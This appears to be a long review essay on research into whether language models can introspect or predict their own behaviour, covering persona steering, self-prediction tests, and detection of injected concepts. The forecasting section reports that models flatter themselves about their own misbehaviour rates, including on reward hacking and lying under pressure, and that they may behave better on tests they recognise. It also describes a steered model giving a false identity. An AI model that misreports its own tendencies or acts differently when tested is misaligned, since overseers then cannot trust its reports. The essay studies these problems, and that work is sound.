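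But the activations come from the text of the answers, so the axis may partly reflect how the text sounds. When the researchers fed the role-play answers of Gemma, one of the three models, to its base version, each role's point lay in almost exactly the same direction as before. Reading a character's lines therefore puts a network in much the same state as writing them, which makes the axis a doubtful measure of who the network "is" at a given moment.

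Steering is better evidence that the axis matters for self-reports. The researchers prompted the models with 50 roles close to the Assistant and asked questions such as "Are you a large language model?" Gemma, prompted as a statistician, answered that it was a language model and didn't really think as a human statistician does. When steered away from the Assistant, it called itself "a devotee of the statistical gospel" and discussed language models as "fascinating constructs", as if it were not one of them. Qwen, prompted as a debugger, gave its name as Qwen, but when steered it identified itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. These examples were selected, but steering away from the Assistant made such answers more common in all three models.

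Steering changed an internal state, and the self-report changed with it, but the new report is false as a description of the network, which does not have a decade of experience. A report can therefore depend causally on an altered state without describing that state. If Alex Carter had said that he felt less like an assistant than usual, he might have been right.

The axis also raises a practical problem for introspection research, because questioning a model at length about its inner life may change which character is answering. In simulated conversations, requests for help with code kept the models close to the Assistant, but emotional conversations and discussions of the model's own nature moved them away. Demands that the model reflect on its own processes or describe what its existence feels like were among the messages that moved it furthest. In one conversation, Qwen began by saying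 "I am not aware in the way you are" and ended by praising the user as a pioneer of a new kind of mind.

Lu and colleagues could prevent this with activation capping. Whenever the activations *h* fall below a chosen level *τ* along the axis *v*, the method raises them to *τ* by replacing *h* with *h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)*, where *⟨h, v⟩* is the position along the axis. When the researchers replayed the conversation with capping, Qwen kept hedging. The same method could keep the same character speaking during a test of introspection, but it would also alter the activations the model is supposed to report on.

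### The Assistant in a user's coin flip

The Assistant may also influence what other characters say. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user offers one of two tasks, depending on a coin flip. Heads means working out the chance that two dice add up to seven, and tails means writing a program to poison a city's water supply as harmfully as possible. The message breaks off just before the result, so the network has to write the user's next word. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%.

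The researchers tried 50 versions, pairing each of five tasks that Claude likes with each of five that it dislikes and swapping which side of the coin stood for which. Across these versions, the model gave substantially more probability to the result that led to the task it preferred, so a liking for the word "heads" does not explain the effect. The base model typically stayed near 50%. Post-training had somehow made the Assistant's preferences affect the model's predictions of what the user would say.

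They offer three explanations. The network itself may have acquired the Assistant's preferences, it may have learned to predict stories in which events go the Assistant's way, or the Assistant's traits may have spread to every character the network writes. The third would cause the most trouble for comparisons between speakers, because a pirate character, for example, would share some of the Assistant's traits.

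A more mundane explanation is that post-training taught the network to avoid dangerous text, whoever is speaking. When the researchers gave the same model the start of a numbered list of instructions for making anthrax, with no user or assistant in the text, it always changed the subject. In the coin flip they describe, the task Claude dislikes is also dangerous. One test would be to pair a task Claude enjoys with a harmless but tedious one. If the coin still lands more often on the enjoyable task, avoidance of danger can't be the reason.

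Whatever the cause, the influence does not reach all text. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given "Please write me a poem about cats" without chat formatting, it continued the line as though it came from a Python file. The coin flip also measures only the words the network is likely to produce. Finding out whether the Assistant's preference is active while the network writes as the user would require looking for it in the activations during the user's turn.

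## Predicting one's own behaviour in character

An experimenter shows a model a question and asks for the second letter of the answer it would write. The experimenter then checks that letter against the answer the model gives in a separate conversation. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) made questions like this the standard test of self-prediction. It compares the model's predictions about itself with a second model's predictions about it.

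Binder and colleagues recorded a model's answers to many prompts and noted one property of each answer, such as its second character. They used these records to fine-tune both that model and a second model to predict the property from a hypothetical question. Both models then predicted this property of the first model's answers to new prompts. Llama 3 70B was right about itself 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, the more capable model, was right about Llama only 31.8% of the time.

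A model might predict its own behaviour well by remembering facts about its old answers. To test this, the researchers took a model that had learned to predict itself and trained it to behave differently, without further training in self-prediction. Its predictions moved towards the new behaviour.

The advantage disappeared on other tasks. For some properties, mostly those of long answers, the models did no better than always guessing the most common answer. Models were also no better than outsiders at predicting whether a hint or a follow-up question would sway them. Practice at self-prediction didn't clearly help on a separate test of what models know about themselves and their circumstances. Lindsey mentions a similar failure in earlier work by Laine and colleagues, where models did only marginally better than chance at predicting which of two equally good rules they would follow.

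Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may predict its own behaviour by self-simulation, working out internally what it would answer and then reading off the requested property, such as the answer's second letter. A single pass through the network may be enough to simulate a word but not a page, which would explain the failures on long answers. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) treats self-simulation as a form of privileged access because nobody can recover the simulated answer from the prompt alone. But a network could simulate its answer without representing anything about its own state, much as a person can find out what they would say by starting to say it under their breath.

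Self-simulation should work for characters too. *Me, Myself, and π* writes a model's policy as *π(a|s)*, the probability of each next word *a* after a text *s*, and treats a forecast as some function of that policy and text. A character's description is part of *s*, so while the librarian's prompt is in place, a network that simulates its own answer simulates hers. She could then predict herself well without having learned anything about herself. To predict the default model, the network would have to simulate an answer to a text without her description, even though it has just read that description. Self-simulation could therefore produce the pattern that the speaker account predicts, even if the network contains nothing specific to the librarian.

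### Similar models as outsiders

Llama may have predicted its own answers better than GPT-4o did for a simpler reason than introspection. The two models had different training data and tendencies, and a model resembles itself more than any other model. Whatever makes Llama good at predicting models like itself will also make it good at predicting itself. Training GPT-4o on Llama's answers reduces this advantage but may not eliminate it.

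Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, dealt with this by using outsiders that were almost identical to the model they had to predict. They tested 21 open models, some of which differed only in the random numbers from which training began. For two sentences that differ slightly, such as a grammatical one and an ungrammatical one, they measured a model's preference in two ways:

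- *Directly*, as log *P*(sentence 1) − log *P*(sentence 2), where *P* is the probability that the network assigns to the sentence.
- *By asking*, with questions such as "Which sentence is a better English sentence?" The preference is then the difference between the log probabilities of the answers "1" and "2", averaged over both orders of the sentences.

If a model can introspect on its grammar, its answers should match its own direct preferences better than those of a near-twin. The researchers looked at the 294 sentence pairs on which the models disagreed enough for a difference to show. The correlation between a model's answers and its own preferences never exceeded 0.25, and it was not significantly higher than the correlation with a near-twin's preferences. After the researchers allowed for how similar the models were, a model's answers matched its own preferences slightly less well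 than expected. A second experiment, in which models chose between two possible next words, gave the same result for Wikipedia, news, nonsense sentences and random strings of words.

Song and her co-authors tested models that, unlike Binder's, had not been trained to predict themselves, and they acknowledge that larger or closed models might do better. A model might also be able to forecast a one-word answer even if it can't report the probability it assigns to a sentence. But Song's objection still applies to Binder's result. Even the follow-up with altered behaviour doesn't answer it, because a nearly identical model given the same extra training might have made the same forecasts.

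The temperature experiment by Song and colleagues shows a different problem: a model's report about itself can depend on the style of the text it has just written. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks tokens. The researchers asked four models from OpenAI and Google to write a factual, neutral or crazy sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game), and then to say whether their temperature was high or low. The true setting ranged from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1. Every model nearly always answered "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one. The researchers also compared each model's verdict on its own sentence with other models' verdicts on the same sentence, and none did better than chance.

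This test was hard to pass because the temperature acts after the network has computed its probabilities, so the network receives only the resulting words, never the setting. The failure is therefore weak evidence about whether a model can predict its own choices. It is better evidence about how playing a character affects a model's self-reports. An instruction to be crazy was enough to determine the reported temperature, and a pirate prompt changes the style of a text at least as much, so a model playing a pirate would probably report a high temperature at any setting.

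### Newer tasks without practice

*Me, Myself, and π* looks for privileged access in models that have had no practice at self-prediction. It uses four tasks, all without written reasoning:

- *Predicting a word.* The model names the first, second or up to the tenth word that it would write in reply to a prompt.
- *Predicting a moral choice.* The model forecasts which side of a dilemma it would take after reasoning at length.
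- *Reconstructing a prompt.* The model sees one of its answers and five versions of a question, and picks the version that produced the answer.
- *Giving clues.* The model writes ten indirect clues to a secret word, and a fresh copy of the model guesses the word.

On average, a model did better on these tasks than other models did when all were tested on that model's behaviour (*p* = 0.021). This supports Binder's conclusion without the fine-tuning that Song and her co-authors objected to. However, the other models had no training on the target model's behaviour, and the comparison did not control for how similar the models were. The clue task also left little room for differences, since every model scored above 90%.

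In the moral dilemmas, GPT-5.2 forecast the probabilities of the choices it would make after reasoning. The experimenters compared both this forecast and the model's immediate answers with its choices after reasoning, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The forecast was much closer than the immediate answers were, so the model was doing more than reporting its first inclination.

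But the question may simply have made the model analyse the dilemma more carefully. In a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, the experimenters found that asking for a forecast spread attention over more of the dilemma, and this accounted for 23.9% of the change in the model's answer at the layer they examined. They conjecture that the spread leads to a more careful analysis. That would bring the forecast closer to the reasoned choice even without self-knowledge, and another model that read the dilemma carefully might get just as close.

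The same paper trained Qwen3-8B on 500 questions whose answers had an arbitrary first or second word. When asked afterwards what its first word would be, the model tended to give the word it had learned. The model may be predicting its answer, or the question may simply trigger the word now associated with that prompt.

### Rates instead of single answers

Developers usually need to know how often a model will give in to pressure or misuse a tool, rather than details such as the second letter of an answer. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models to forecast such rates on nine behavioural evaluations. The evaluations covered demographic bias, sycophancy, general capability, reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored), misuse and lying under pressure, and several kinds of behaviour as an agent. The study tested six small or medium models, as well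 as Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and it counted each of these three both with and without reasoning, for a total of twelve entries.

Each evaluation has many conditions. In the sycophancy test, a condition is an academic subject, and the rate is how often the model abandons a correct answer when the user pushes back. The score is the correlation *r* between forecast and measured rates, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation. A model that gives in more often on law than on algebra scores well if it forecasts a higher rate for law. A model that forecasts the same rate for every subject gets 0.

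To test whether a model's forecast was specifically about itself, Blandfort and Pawar gave it the same information but asked what "capable AI agents in general" would do. They also averaged other models' forecasts about *themselves* and compared the average with the tested model's behaviour.

| What the models saw | Forecast about itself | Forecast about AI agents in general | Other models' forecasts about themselves, averaged |
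|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

Given only a description, models could barely predict where they would misbehave. Seeing the exact questions improved their predictions, but asking them about AI agents in general instead of themselves worked at least as well (0.24 and 0.28, a difference within the margin of error).

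The 0.35 is for an average of many forecasts, which has less noise than a single forecast and so tends to correlate better with anything. A fairer comparison takes each model's forecasts one at a time. These correlated at 0.27 with the model's own behaviour and at 0.25 with other models' behaviour.

Models' forecasts of their own behaviour improved little even when Blandfort and Pawar showed them their measured rates in other conditions, reaching only 0.19. Claude Sonnet 4, a separate model, reached 0.28 from the same records. The average behaviour of the other models predicted that of the model under test at 0.53, without any model being asked for a forecast.

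These results would mean little if all models behaved alike, because there would be nothing specific to each model to predict. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated how much of the reliable variation in each evaluation was specific to one model, as 1 − (*r*<sub>pool</sub>/*c*)², where *r*<sub>pool</sub> is the correlation between the model's rates and the other models' average rates, and *c* is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. The share was only about 0.04 for general capability, because models mostly find the same subjects hard, but about 0.97 for agents' compliance with a policy. Models still predicted their own behaviour poorly in the compliance evaluation, although they had seen only the opening of what could become a long interaction.

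A model's forecasts from the exact questions may reflect some self-knowledge, because they still correlated with its own behaviour at 0.12 after the researchers controlled for the other models' average behaviour. The correlation for direct self-reports was 0.04, which could be chance. But the 0.12 could also come from reading the questions well in ways that the other models' average misses.

Model scale made no clear difference. On the four evaluations that suited both groups, forecasts made from the exact questions scored 0.36 for the frontier models and 0.32 for the smaller ones. The frontier models also predicted the smaller models' behaviour about as well as their own.

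### A flattering bias

Models consistently made more favourable forecasts when asked about "you" than when asked about AI agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, the rates they forecast for themselves were lower by 0.15, on a scale from 0 to 1, when they saw only a description, and by 0.09 when they saw the exact questions. On general capability, where a high score is good, they rated themselves higher. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would never give in to pushback in any subject.

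A correlation can miss a bias like this, because a model that subtracts the same amount from every forecast still gets the order right. The bias lowers the correlation only when it makes the forecasts too similar, as it did with Llama's zeros. A character's vanity can bias its forecasts in other ways. A pirate may boast of treachery he would never commit, while a saint may deny every fault. Experimenters therefore have to score whether a character's forecasts are in the right order separately from whether they are too high or too low.

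The bias also makes it harder to tell ignorance from dishonesty. Blandfort and Pawar tried a way of asking that let a model admit to bad behaviour without saying which behaviour it meant. This uncovered no hidden knowledge, but they concede their checks can't fully separate a model that doesn't know from one that won't say. Models may also recognise public tests and behave better on them than they would elsewhere. A single number may also leave out what a model knows about when it would give in.

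Blandfort and Pawar's results are nevertheless compatible with Binder's. They suggest that a model computes its answer to a short question in a single pass through the network, so training can connect a report to that answer, whereas a rate across hundreds of situations is a property of the weights that no single pass contains. They also fine-tuned four models on records of the models' own behaviour. Training on single prompts improved forecasts for single prompts but not for rates, and training on rates didn't help the models use the exact questions. The training also changed the behaviour that the models had to predict, so they partly learned to describe how they had behaved before it.

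The no-access account therefore fits even the Assistant's predictions of rates fairly well, because most of what the Assistant says about its tendencies is true of AI assistants in general. To show self-knowledge, a character would have to predict its behaviour better than an outsider could from a stereotype, and the character's description gives the outsider a much more specific stereotype to work from.

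### What characters say and what they do

Giving a model a personality changes its answers to a questionnaire more easily than it changes what the model does. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, prompted twelve chat models to be either agreeable or self-controlled. The models filled in standard questionnaires about personality and self-regulation, then did a task in which the trait ought to matter:

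- *Sycophancy* for the agreeable character. The model answered a moral dilemma, then saw it again with a user's contrary opinion, and the researchers noted whether it switched.
- *Risk-taking* for the self-controlled character. The model decided how many of 32 cards to turn over, where good cards earn points and bad cards lose them.

Han and colleagues then tried to tell from the answers whether a model had received the personality prompt. In one comparison, the odds that it had were about 50 times higher for each increase of one standard deviation in self-reported agreeableness. The same increase in sycophancy multiplied the odds by only 1.03, which was not a detectable effect. One wording of the prompt had a small but detectable effect on sycophancy. Under no wording could risk-taking be used to tell reliably whether a model had been prompted to be self-controlled.

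This is weaker evidence against self-knowledge than it looks. A model that calls itself agreeable has not predicted that it will change its mind about a moral dilemma. Even in people, broad personality traits correlate with specific behaviours at about 0.2 at most. The default Assistant is also already agreeable because post-training tends to raise this trait, and the prompt may have had little left to change.

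Much of the same team addressed the first problem in a later study, *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026). They asked eleven models about the specific behaviour that each test would measure. For example, they asked whether the model intended to turn cards over carefully in this game, rather than whether it was cautious in general. They reused the card game and the sycophancy task, and added two tests that the earlier study had run, but not on its agreeable and self-controlled characters. The honesty test measured whether a model's confidence was well calibrated, and the implicit bias test had the model pair social groups with good or bad words.

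They first ran all the experiments without characters, varying only the temperature, the random seed and minor wording in the system prompt. In one version the questionnaire and the task shared a conversation, and in the other they were in separate conversations. They then replaced these variations with thirty character descriptions, chosen to differ in background, occupation and personality, and they report how well self-reports matched behaviour in separate conversations.

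| Task | No character, one conversation | No character, separate conversations | Thirty characters, separate conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.09 |
| Card game | 0.22 | 0.12 | no clear change |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | −0.63 |

Each number is a correlation within a model, averaged over the models. In the last column, characters who said they would stand firm gave in almost as often as characters who said they would not. The negative numbers for implicit bias mean models with stronger intentions to be unbiased gave *more* stereotyped answers.

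Self-reports of sycophancy closely matched behaviour when the questionnaire and the task shared a conversation, because the questionnaire changed the behaviour. Kocielnik and colleagues found that models tend to adopt a policy after being asked to evaluate it. Models' self-reports were fairly similar whether or not the task followed in the same conversation (a correlation of 0.59), but their sycophancy in the two settings was unrelated (−0.02). Once a model has written that it will stand firm, that statement is in its context and can influence its later answers. Any reader of the transcript could have predicted that the model would act consistently with it.

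Giving the models a character made their self-reports on the questionnaire more consistent between conversations in three quarters of the combinations of model and task. Without characters, the self-reports of nine models had failed to predict their behaviour in separate conversations, and adding characters did not change this for any of them. For Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, the two models whose self-reports had predicted their behaviour, the match remained positive but became weaker.

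The characters may have changed how the model describes itself more than how it acts. *ANIMASK* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used story worlds made from books and scripts to compare what the character did at each decision with what the same model did without the character. In three out of four choices, the model's default was already something the character would accept. When the two differed, the model cautiously held back where the character would have pressed on. Interviews within the story confirmed that the character was still present.

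A bold captain may sincerely announce that he will attack, in the sense that the announcement fits him, and then behave like a careful assistant. On the speaker account, he has failed to predict himself, whereas on the network account, he could in principle have known that the network would hold back. Neither personality study can distinguish between the two accounts, because neither included predictions of what the default model would do.

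### When a character's forecast comes true

*Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (Mannekote, Davies and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing self-prediction in character. It used the Trust Game, in which a player with $10 decides how much to send to a second player. The amount sent is tripled, and the second player decides how much to send back. Llama 3.1 (in two sizes) and Gemma 2 played the first player, with a description of the player's age, education, politics and personality.

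In the part of the study that followed individual characters, a model forecast how much its character would send in each round and then played the round. To make the forecasts fair, the experimenters fixed the second player's behaviour to always return $1, $3 or $5 (or whatever it had, if less). They scored the forecasts by the average dollar difference between the amounts forecast and sent. For most combinations of model and opponent, the error grew as the model forecast further ahead, from one round to six.

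The models also predicted which kinds of people would send more, for instance whether older players are more generous than younger ones. For all three models, the predicted order only partly matched what the characters then did. Putting a model's own predictions into the prompt raised the match from 0.50 to 0.80 in the larger Llama model and from 0.40 to 1.00 in the smaller one, but lowered it from 0.40 to almost zero in Gemma. The improvement in the Llama models resembles the effect of a shared conversation, since the predictions were in the prompt when the characters chose.

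Suppose a cautious librarian forecasts that she will send $3, and she later does so in a separate conversation. Another model that had read her description might also have predicted $3. Mannekote and colleagues did not compare a character's forecasts with another model's, and neither did the two personality studies, which tested only whether a character's self-description matched its conduct. All three studies can therefore show that a character fails to predict itself, but a correct prediction would not show privileged access.

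The missing control is an outside model given the same character description and account of the game, and preferably some of the character's earlier choices. Nobody appears to have published Binder's test with characters in this form. Searches of preprints since 2025 found nothing closer than the Trust Game study, though they could have missed a blog or forum post.

One outsider would not be enough to separate the accounts, so a fuller test would compare the librarian's forecasts with those of two, both reading about her in the third person: the same network speaking as the Assistant, and a different model. If the librarian and the Assistant both beat the different model, the knowledge probably belongs to the network. If only the librarian does, the forecast depends on her prompt being in place, which fits both the speaker account and self-simulation. If neither does, the description was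 enough to make the forecasts. The experimenter would also ask the librarian about the default model, as in the earlier example with invented numbers.

The objections to the tests of the Assistant apply here as well. The different model should be as similar as possible to the one it predicts, ideally a near-twin like the ones Song and her co-authors used. The librarian should also forecast what cautious librarians played by AI models do in general, to check whether her answer is specific to her. Most importantly, the scored choices should come from the quarter or so on which the character and the default model differ, because on the rest a forecast about either one will fit both. Short answers would suit a first attempt, since a network may be able to simulate one word in a librarian's voice but not six rounds of a game.

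## Reporting injected concepts in character

When a model playing a cautious librarian predicts the character's choices, anyone who has read the character's description may predict them just as well. Nobody can guess an injected concept from that description, because the concept appears nowhere in the prompt.

### How a trial works

Suppose the concept is bread. The experimenter gives the model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and records the activations at one layer, at the last token before the reply. She does the same for many unrelated words and averages the results. The difference is the vector for bread:

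*v*<sub>bread</sub> = *h*<sub>bread</sub> − *h*<sub>average</sub>

The subtraction removes whatever the prompts have in common, such as a user asking for information. The experimenter then starts a new conversation and adds the vector at the same layer, so that the activations *h* become *h* + *α* · *v*<sub>bread</sub>, where *α* is the injection strength. In Lindsey's version, the injection starts just before the question and lasts throughout the reply.

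In a short conversation, the user says he is a researcher who can inject "thoughts" into the model's mind and will do so in half the trials. The model agrees to take part. The user then asks whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.

A second language model grades the replies. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues calculate four rates from the grades:

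| Measure | What the model has to do | Trials counted |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | Say that it notices an injected thought | With an injection |
| False positive rate | Say that it notices an injected thought | Without an injection |
| Introspection rate | Say that it notices one and name the concept | With an injection |
| Forced identification rate | Name the concept after the experimenter has started its reply with a "yes" | With an injection |

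A speaker who always says "yes" has a detection rate of 100%, so the detection rate is informative only if it is higher than the false positive rate. Forced identification is useful with speakers who are reluctant to admit anything, because the experimenter has already told them that a concept was injected. But it is also the easier half of the task, because injecting a bread vector into a late layer makes the network likely to write "bread" whether or not it has detected anything unusual.

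Macar and colleagues ran most of their trials on Gemma3-27B, an open model with 62 layers, and got the best results by injecting at layer 37 with a strength of 4. The average detection rate across 500 concepts was 38.2%, but the model detected 55 of them at least 90% of the time and never detected 63. It detected garlic in every trial, adding that it could "practically smell it", but never detected silk.

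### The first words of the reply

Lindsey tested nine Claude models, all released before Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the results may not hold for current models. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 each noticed and named the injected concept in about 20% of trials when it was injected at the best strength and the best layer, about two thirds of the way through the network. None of the nine models claimed an injection in 100 trials without one.

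A reply counted only if the model reported a thought before mentioning what it was about, so that it could not have inferred the thought from its own words. In one trial that would fail this test, the model denied noticing anything and said its mental state felt like "my typical amphitheaters". It then stopped, said this was odd, and correctly reported an injected thought about amphitheaters.

The model might also have said "yes" only because that gave it a chance to talk about amphitheaters. Lindsey therefore tried a version in which the model could talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. Opus 4.1 still detected the injection in 18% of 50 trials. Macar and colleagues told their models that they would lose points for mentioning any concept, and the models still detected injections at a moderate rate without false positives.

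The explanation at the start of the conversation matters a lot. When Lindsey left it out and asked only whether Opus 4.1 was experiencing anything unusual, the injection raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of the 50 replies suggested that the model had noticed the concept itself.

The content of the vector matters less. Subtracting a concept's vector worked about as well as adding it, and random vectors worked in 9 of 100 trials if they were strong enough. In those trials the model named words with no discernible pattern, such as "mirror" and "Pennsylvania". It may have correctly detected a disturbance and then made up its content.

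Injection strength also affects who is speaking. At high strengths, a model injected with "vegetables" wrote that fruits and vegetables were good for it, and one injected with "dust" reported a faint speck of dust. Lindsey describes the first as a loss of the model's sense of identity, so a strong injection might also replace an assigned character, such as a pirate, with a different speaker.

### A push towards "yes"

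The most common objection is that the injection makes the model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. In one version, concept vectors happen to push the output towards agreement. In another, the injection only raises the entropy of the output. If nearly all the probability was already on "no", spreading it out will give some of it to "yes".

To test whether injections make a model more likely to say "yes" in general, Lindsey injected concepts while Opus 4.1 answered unrelated questions whose normal answer is "no". The model did not say "yes" more often. But Macar and colleagues cite Victor Godet, who found that in a Mistral model with 22 billion parameters, injections shifted the answer to questions like "Do you believe that 1+1=3?" about as much as the answer to the question about injected thoughts. Godet later found that the model could still detect injections better than chance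 in a task with no "yes" or "no" in it, so the push towards "yes" was real but did not fully explain the model's reports of injected thoughts.

*Introspection or entropy?* describes a similar test of several open models, with factual questions as the control. It counts replies that only say "yes" separately from replies that say "yes" and name the right concept, both with and without an injection. The stricter count helps because a general drift towards "yes" wouldn't make the model name a specific concept such as "bread". But a vector that pushed the model to say "yes" and then "bread" would still produce a correct report without any detection. The factual questions are needed to rule out the push towards "yes".

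Replications have had mixed results. One post, *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B*, reports a failure on a model with fifteen times as many parameters as Gemma3-27B, so size alone can't explain why Gemma succeeds. Post-training or the choice of layer and injection strength could explain the difference. Macar and colleagues also mention that Theia Vogel replicated the result on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, where the shift between "yes" and "no" depended largely on how the prompt framed the question.

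### How Gemma stops saying "no"

The best reply to the objection comes from Macar and colleagues, who used a tool that breaks the computation in each layer of Gemma into many features, each responding to some pattern. They found two groups of features that matter for detection.

The first group, called gates, promotes the answer "no". The most important gate is in layer 45, and in ordinary text it responds to words that lead up to an emphatic "no". Without an injection, the gates are active and the model denies noticing a thought. The second group, the evidence carriers, consists of hundreds of thousands of features, mostly in the layers just after the injection. Each responds to a particular kind of disturbance. One carrier for granite normally responds to geological terms, while others respond to interjections or to changes of direction in a text. Together, the carriers reduce the gates'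 activity, which lets the model say "yes". Different concepts activate different carriers, but these carriers act on the same gates.

To test this, the researchers injected concepts and then reset the gates to the levels they have without an injection. Detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they instead set the gates to their injected levels without injecting anything, the model claimed an injection in up to 25.1% of trials. Resetting the features that push most strongly towards "yes" had little effect, although those features should have mattered most if injections worked by promoting agreement.

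A second argument against detection depending on a single "yes" direction in activation space comes from opposite vectors. For two concepts A and B, the vectors A − B and B − A point in opposite directions, so a model relying on a single direction could detect only one of them. Among pairs of concepts that the model noticed easily, it detected both vectors 23.3% of the time. The top gate's behavior is consistent with this, since it is most active with no injection and becomes less active whether a vector is added or subtracted. It appears to respond more to whether something is off than to what it is.

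The simpler explanation is still partly right. Macar and colleagues found one direction that separates the concepts Gemma detects from those it doesn't. When they took easily detected concepts and replaced only their component along this direction with that of an undetected concept, detection fell from 66.1% to 39.0%. Steering along the direction also made the model more assertive and less cautious in ordinary conversations. So part of what looks like introspection may depend on how boldly the model is speaking, which is a problem when comparing bold characters with timid ones.

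Naming an injected concept mostly uses different parts of the network from detecting it. Resetting the gates reduced forced identification only from 57.7% to 46.2%. Detection worked best when concepts were injected in the middle layers, whereas forced identification kept improving as injections moved towards the late layers. A character could therefore lose one ability and keep the other.

### Where the ability comes from

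Base models fail the test. Gemma's base model reported an injection in 42.3% of trials without one and in 39.5% to 41.7% of trials with one at strengths up to 4. In a text about a researcher who plants thoughts in an AI, "yes" is a plausible continuation. Lindsey likewise found no base model whose detection rate exceeded its false positive rate.

To find out which part of post-training makes the difference, Macar and colleagues tested OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developers have published a version of the model from each stage. Supervised fine-tuning comes first, and in this stage the network learns to imitate good replies. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) comes second. It uses pairs of replies to the same prompt *x*, a preferred one *y*<sub>w</sub> and a rejected one *y*<sub>l</sub>, and minimises

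−log σ(*β*[*r*(*y*<sub>w</sub>) − *r*(*y*<sub>l</sub>)]), where *r*(*y*) = log *π*(*y*|*x*) − log *π*<sub>ref</sub>(*y*|*x*).

Here *π* is the network in training, *π*<sub>ref</sub> is a frozen copy from before this stage, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and *β* is a constant. The term *r*(*y*) measures how much more likely the reply *y* has become since the stage began. The loss falls as *r* increases for the preferred reply relative to the rejected one.

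After supervised fine-tuning, the model still had a high false positive rate and could not tell the two kinds of trial apart. After DPO, false positives were near zero and detection was moderate. The researchers then took the version from the end of supervised fine-tuning and gave it short extra training of different kinds:

| Extra training | Detection rate minus false positive rate |
|---|---|
| None | −11.5 points |
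| DPO | +14.4 |
| DPO with preferred and rejected replies shuffled at random | +0.6 |
| DPO with preferred and rejected replies exchanged | −21.8 |
| Imitating the preferred replies only | −13.5 |
| Imitating the rejected replies only | −16.2 |

A negative number means that the model claimed an injection more often when there was none than when there was one. This may be partly because injections garble some replies, and the graders count garbled replies as a "no".

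The comparison between replies matters here far more than their subject. Pairs about code alone were enough (+8.3), as were pairs in various languages (+14.9), though neither set was meant to teach the model to report on its inner life. Other parts of post-training must contribute too, because the researchers' own DPO gave Gemma's base model a margin of only 4.6 points at best, compared with 38.2 for Google's released version.

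This counts against a simple form of the Assistant account, in which playing the Assistant is enough to produce the ability. After supervised fine-tuning, a network already replies as the Assistant, yet it falsely reports injected thoughts about as often as a base model does. But DPO also shapes the Assistant, so the account could still be right if the ability depends on this later refinement of the character.

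One commenter on the researchers' summary of *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* suggests that preference training may connect information the network already had to the answer it gives, rather than create the ability from nothing. The base model's results fit this suggestion, because its forced identifications become more accurate as the injection gets stronger, even though its "yes" and "no" answers do not depend on the injected content. If post-training supplies this connection, a test with other speakers must determine whether it works only when the Assistant is answering.

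### Six dialogue formats

Macar and colleagues ran such a test on Gemma, with the same concepts, layer and strength in six formats.

| Format | Who reports | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chat template, the standard format | The Assistant | The baseline, with no false positives |
| The same dialogue in plain text | A speaker labelled as the assistant | Less detection, no false positives |
| Reversed roles | The user | Less detection, no false positives |
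| No roles | Nobody in particular | Less detection, no false positives |
| Alice and Bob | Bob, an AI in a third-person narrative | Confabulation |
| Story | An AI in a scene that the model has to write | Confabulation |

The plain-text format is the most useful for interpreting the others. It keeps the words and labels of the standard dialogue and removes only the template's special markers. Detection falls even though the speaker is still nominally the assistant, so some of the decline in the other formats is probably due to the unfamiliar layout rather than the change of speaker.

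With reversed roles, the network writes the user's turn, so the user has to say whether he detects an injected thought. He sometimes detects one, and he never claims one that isn't there. The format with no roles leaves out the labels as well and presents the exchange as text to be continued. This format also reduces detection but doesn't eliminate it.

In the Alice-and-Bob format, a narrator describes Alice, a researcher, questioning Bob, an AI. In the story format, the model writes a scene in which an AI reports its internal state. In both, the model confabulates, writing about injected thoughts when nobody has injected any. A competent author would do the same, because a scene in which a researcher asks an AI about a planted thought and the AI says it notices nothing is dull. The base model may make up thoughts for the same reason.

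The gates might explain how this works. They make the model answer "no" unless something reduces their activity, so they might have nothing to suppress in a format where "no" is not the expected answer. They respond much less to injections in the base model, which confabulates. If they were also weak while Gemma writes about Bob, that would explain his false positives, and researchers could easily check this using the features they have already identified.

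#### What the formats imply for the four accounts

When the model speaks as Bob or writes the story, its reports follow the genre, which fits the view that it has no access to its own internal states. That view can't explain the reports it gives when speaking as the user, because those depend on whether a concept was injected.

On the network account, every willing speaker should do about equally well. The plain-text result offers an explanation for the lower rates, because changing the layout was enough to lower the rate. Bob's results are harder to explain. He may have access and still say what the plot requires, or he may have no access. His false positives alone don't settle which is true. If he claimed a thought in 40% of trials without an injection and in 70% of trials with one, his claims would be unreliable but would still be evidence of some access.

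The Assistant account predicts lower detection for other speakers, and Macar and colleagues conclude that the ability to detect injected concepts is strongest when the model acts as its trained Assistant. They also find that other speakers have this ability, which rules out the strongest version of the account, that only the Assistant has it. A defender could reply that the user in a post-trained model is not fully separate from the Assistant. In Claude, the Assistant's preferences seem to influence the user's coin flip, and its ability to notice thoughts might carry over to the user in the same way.

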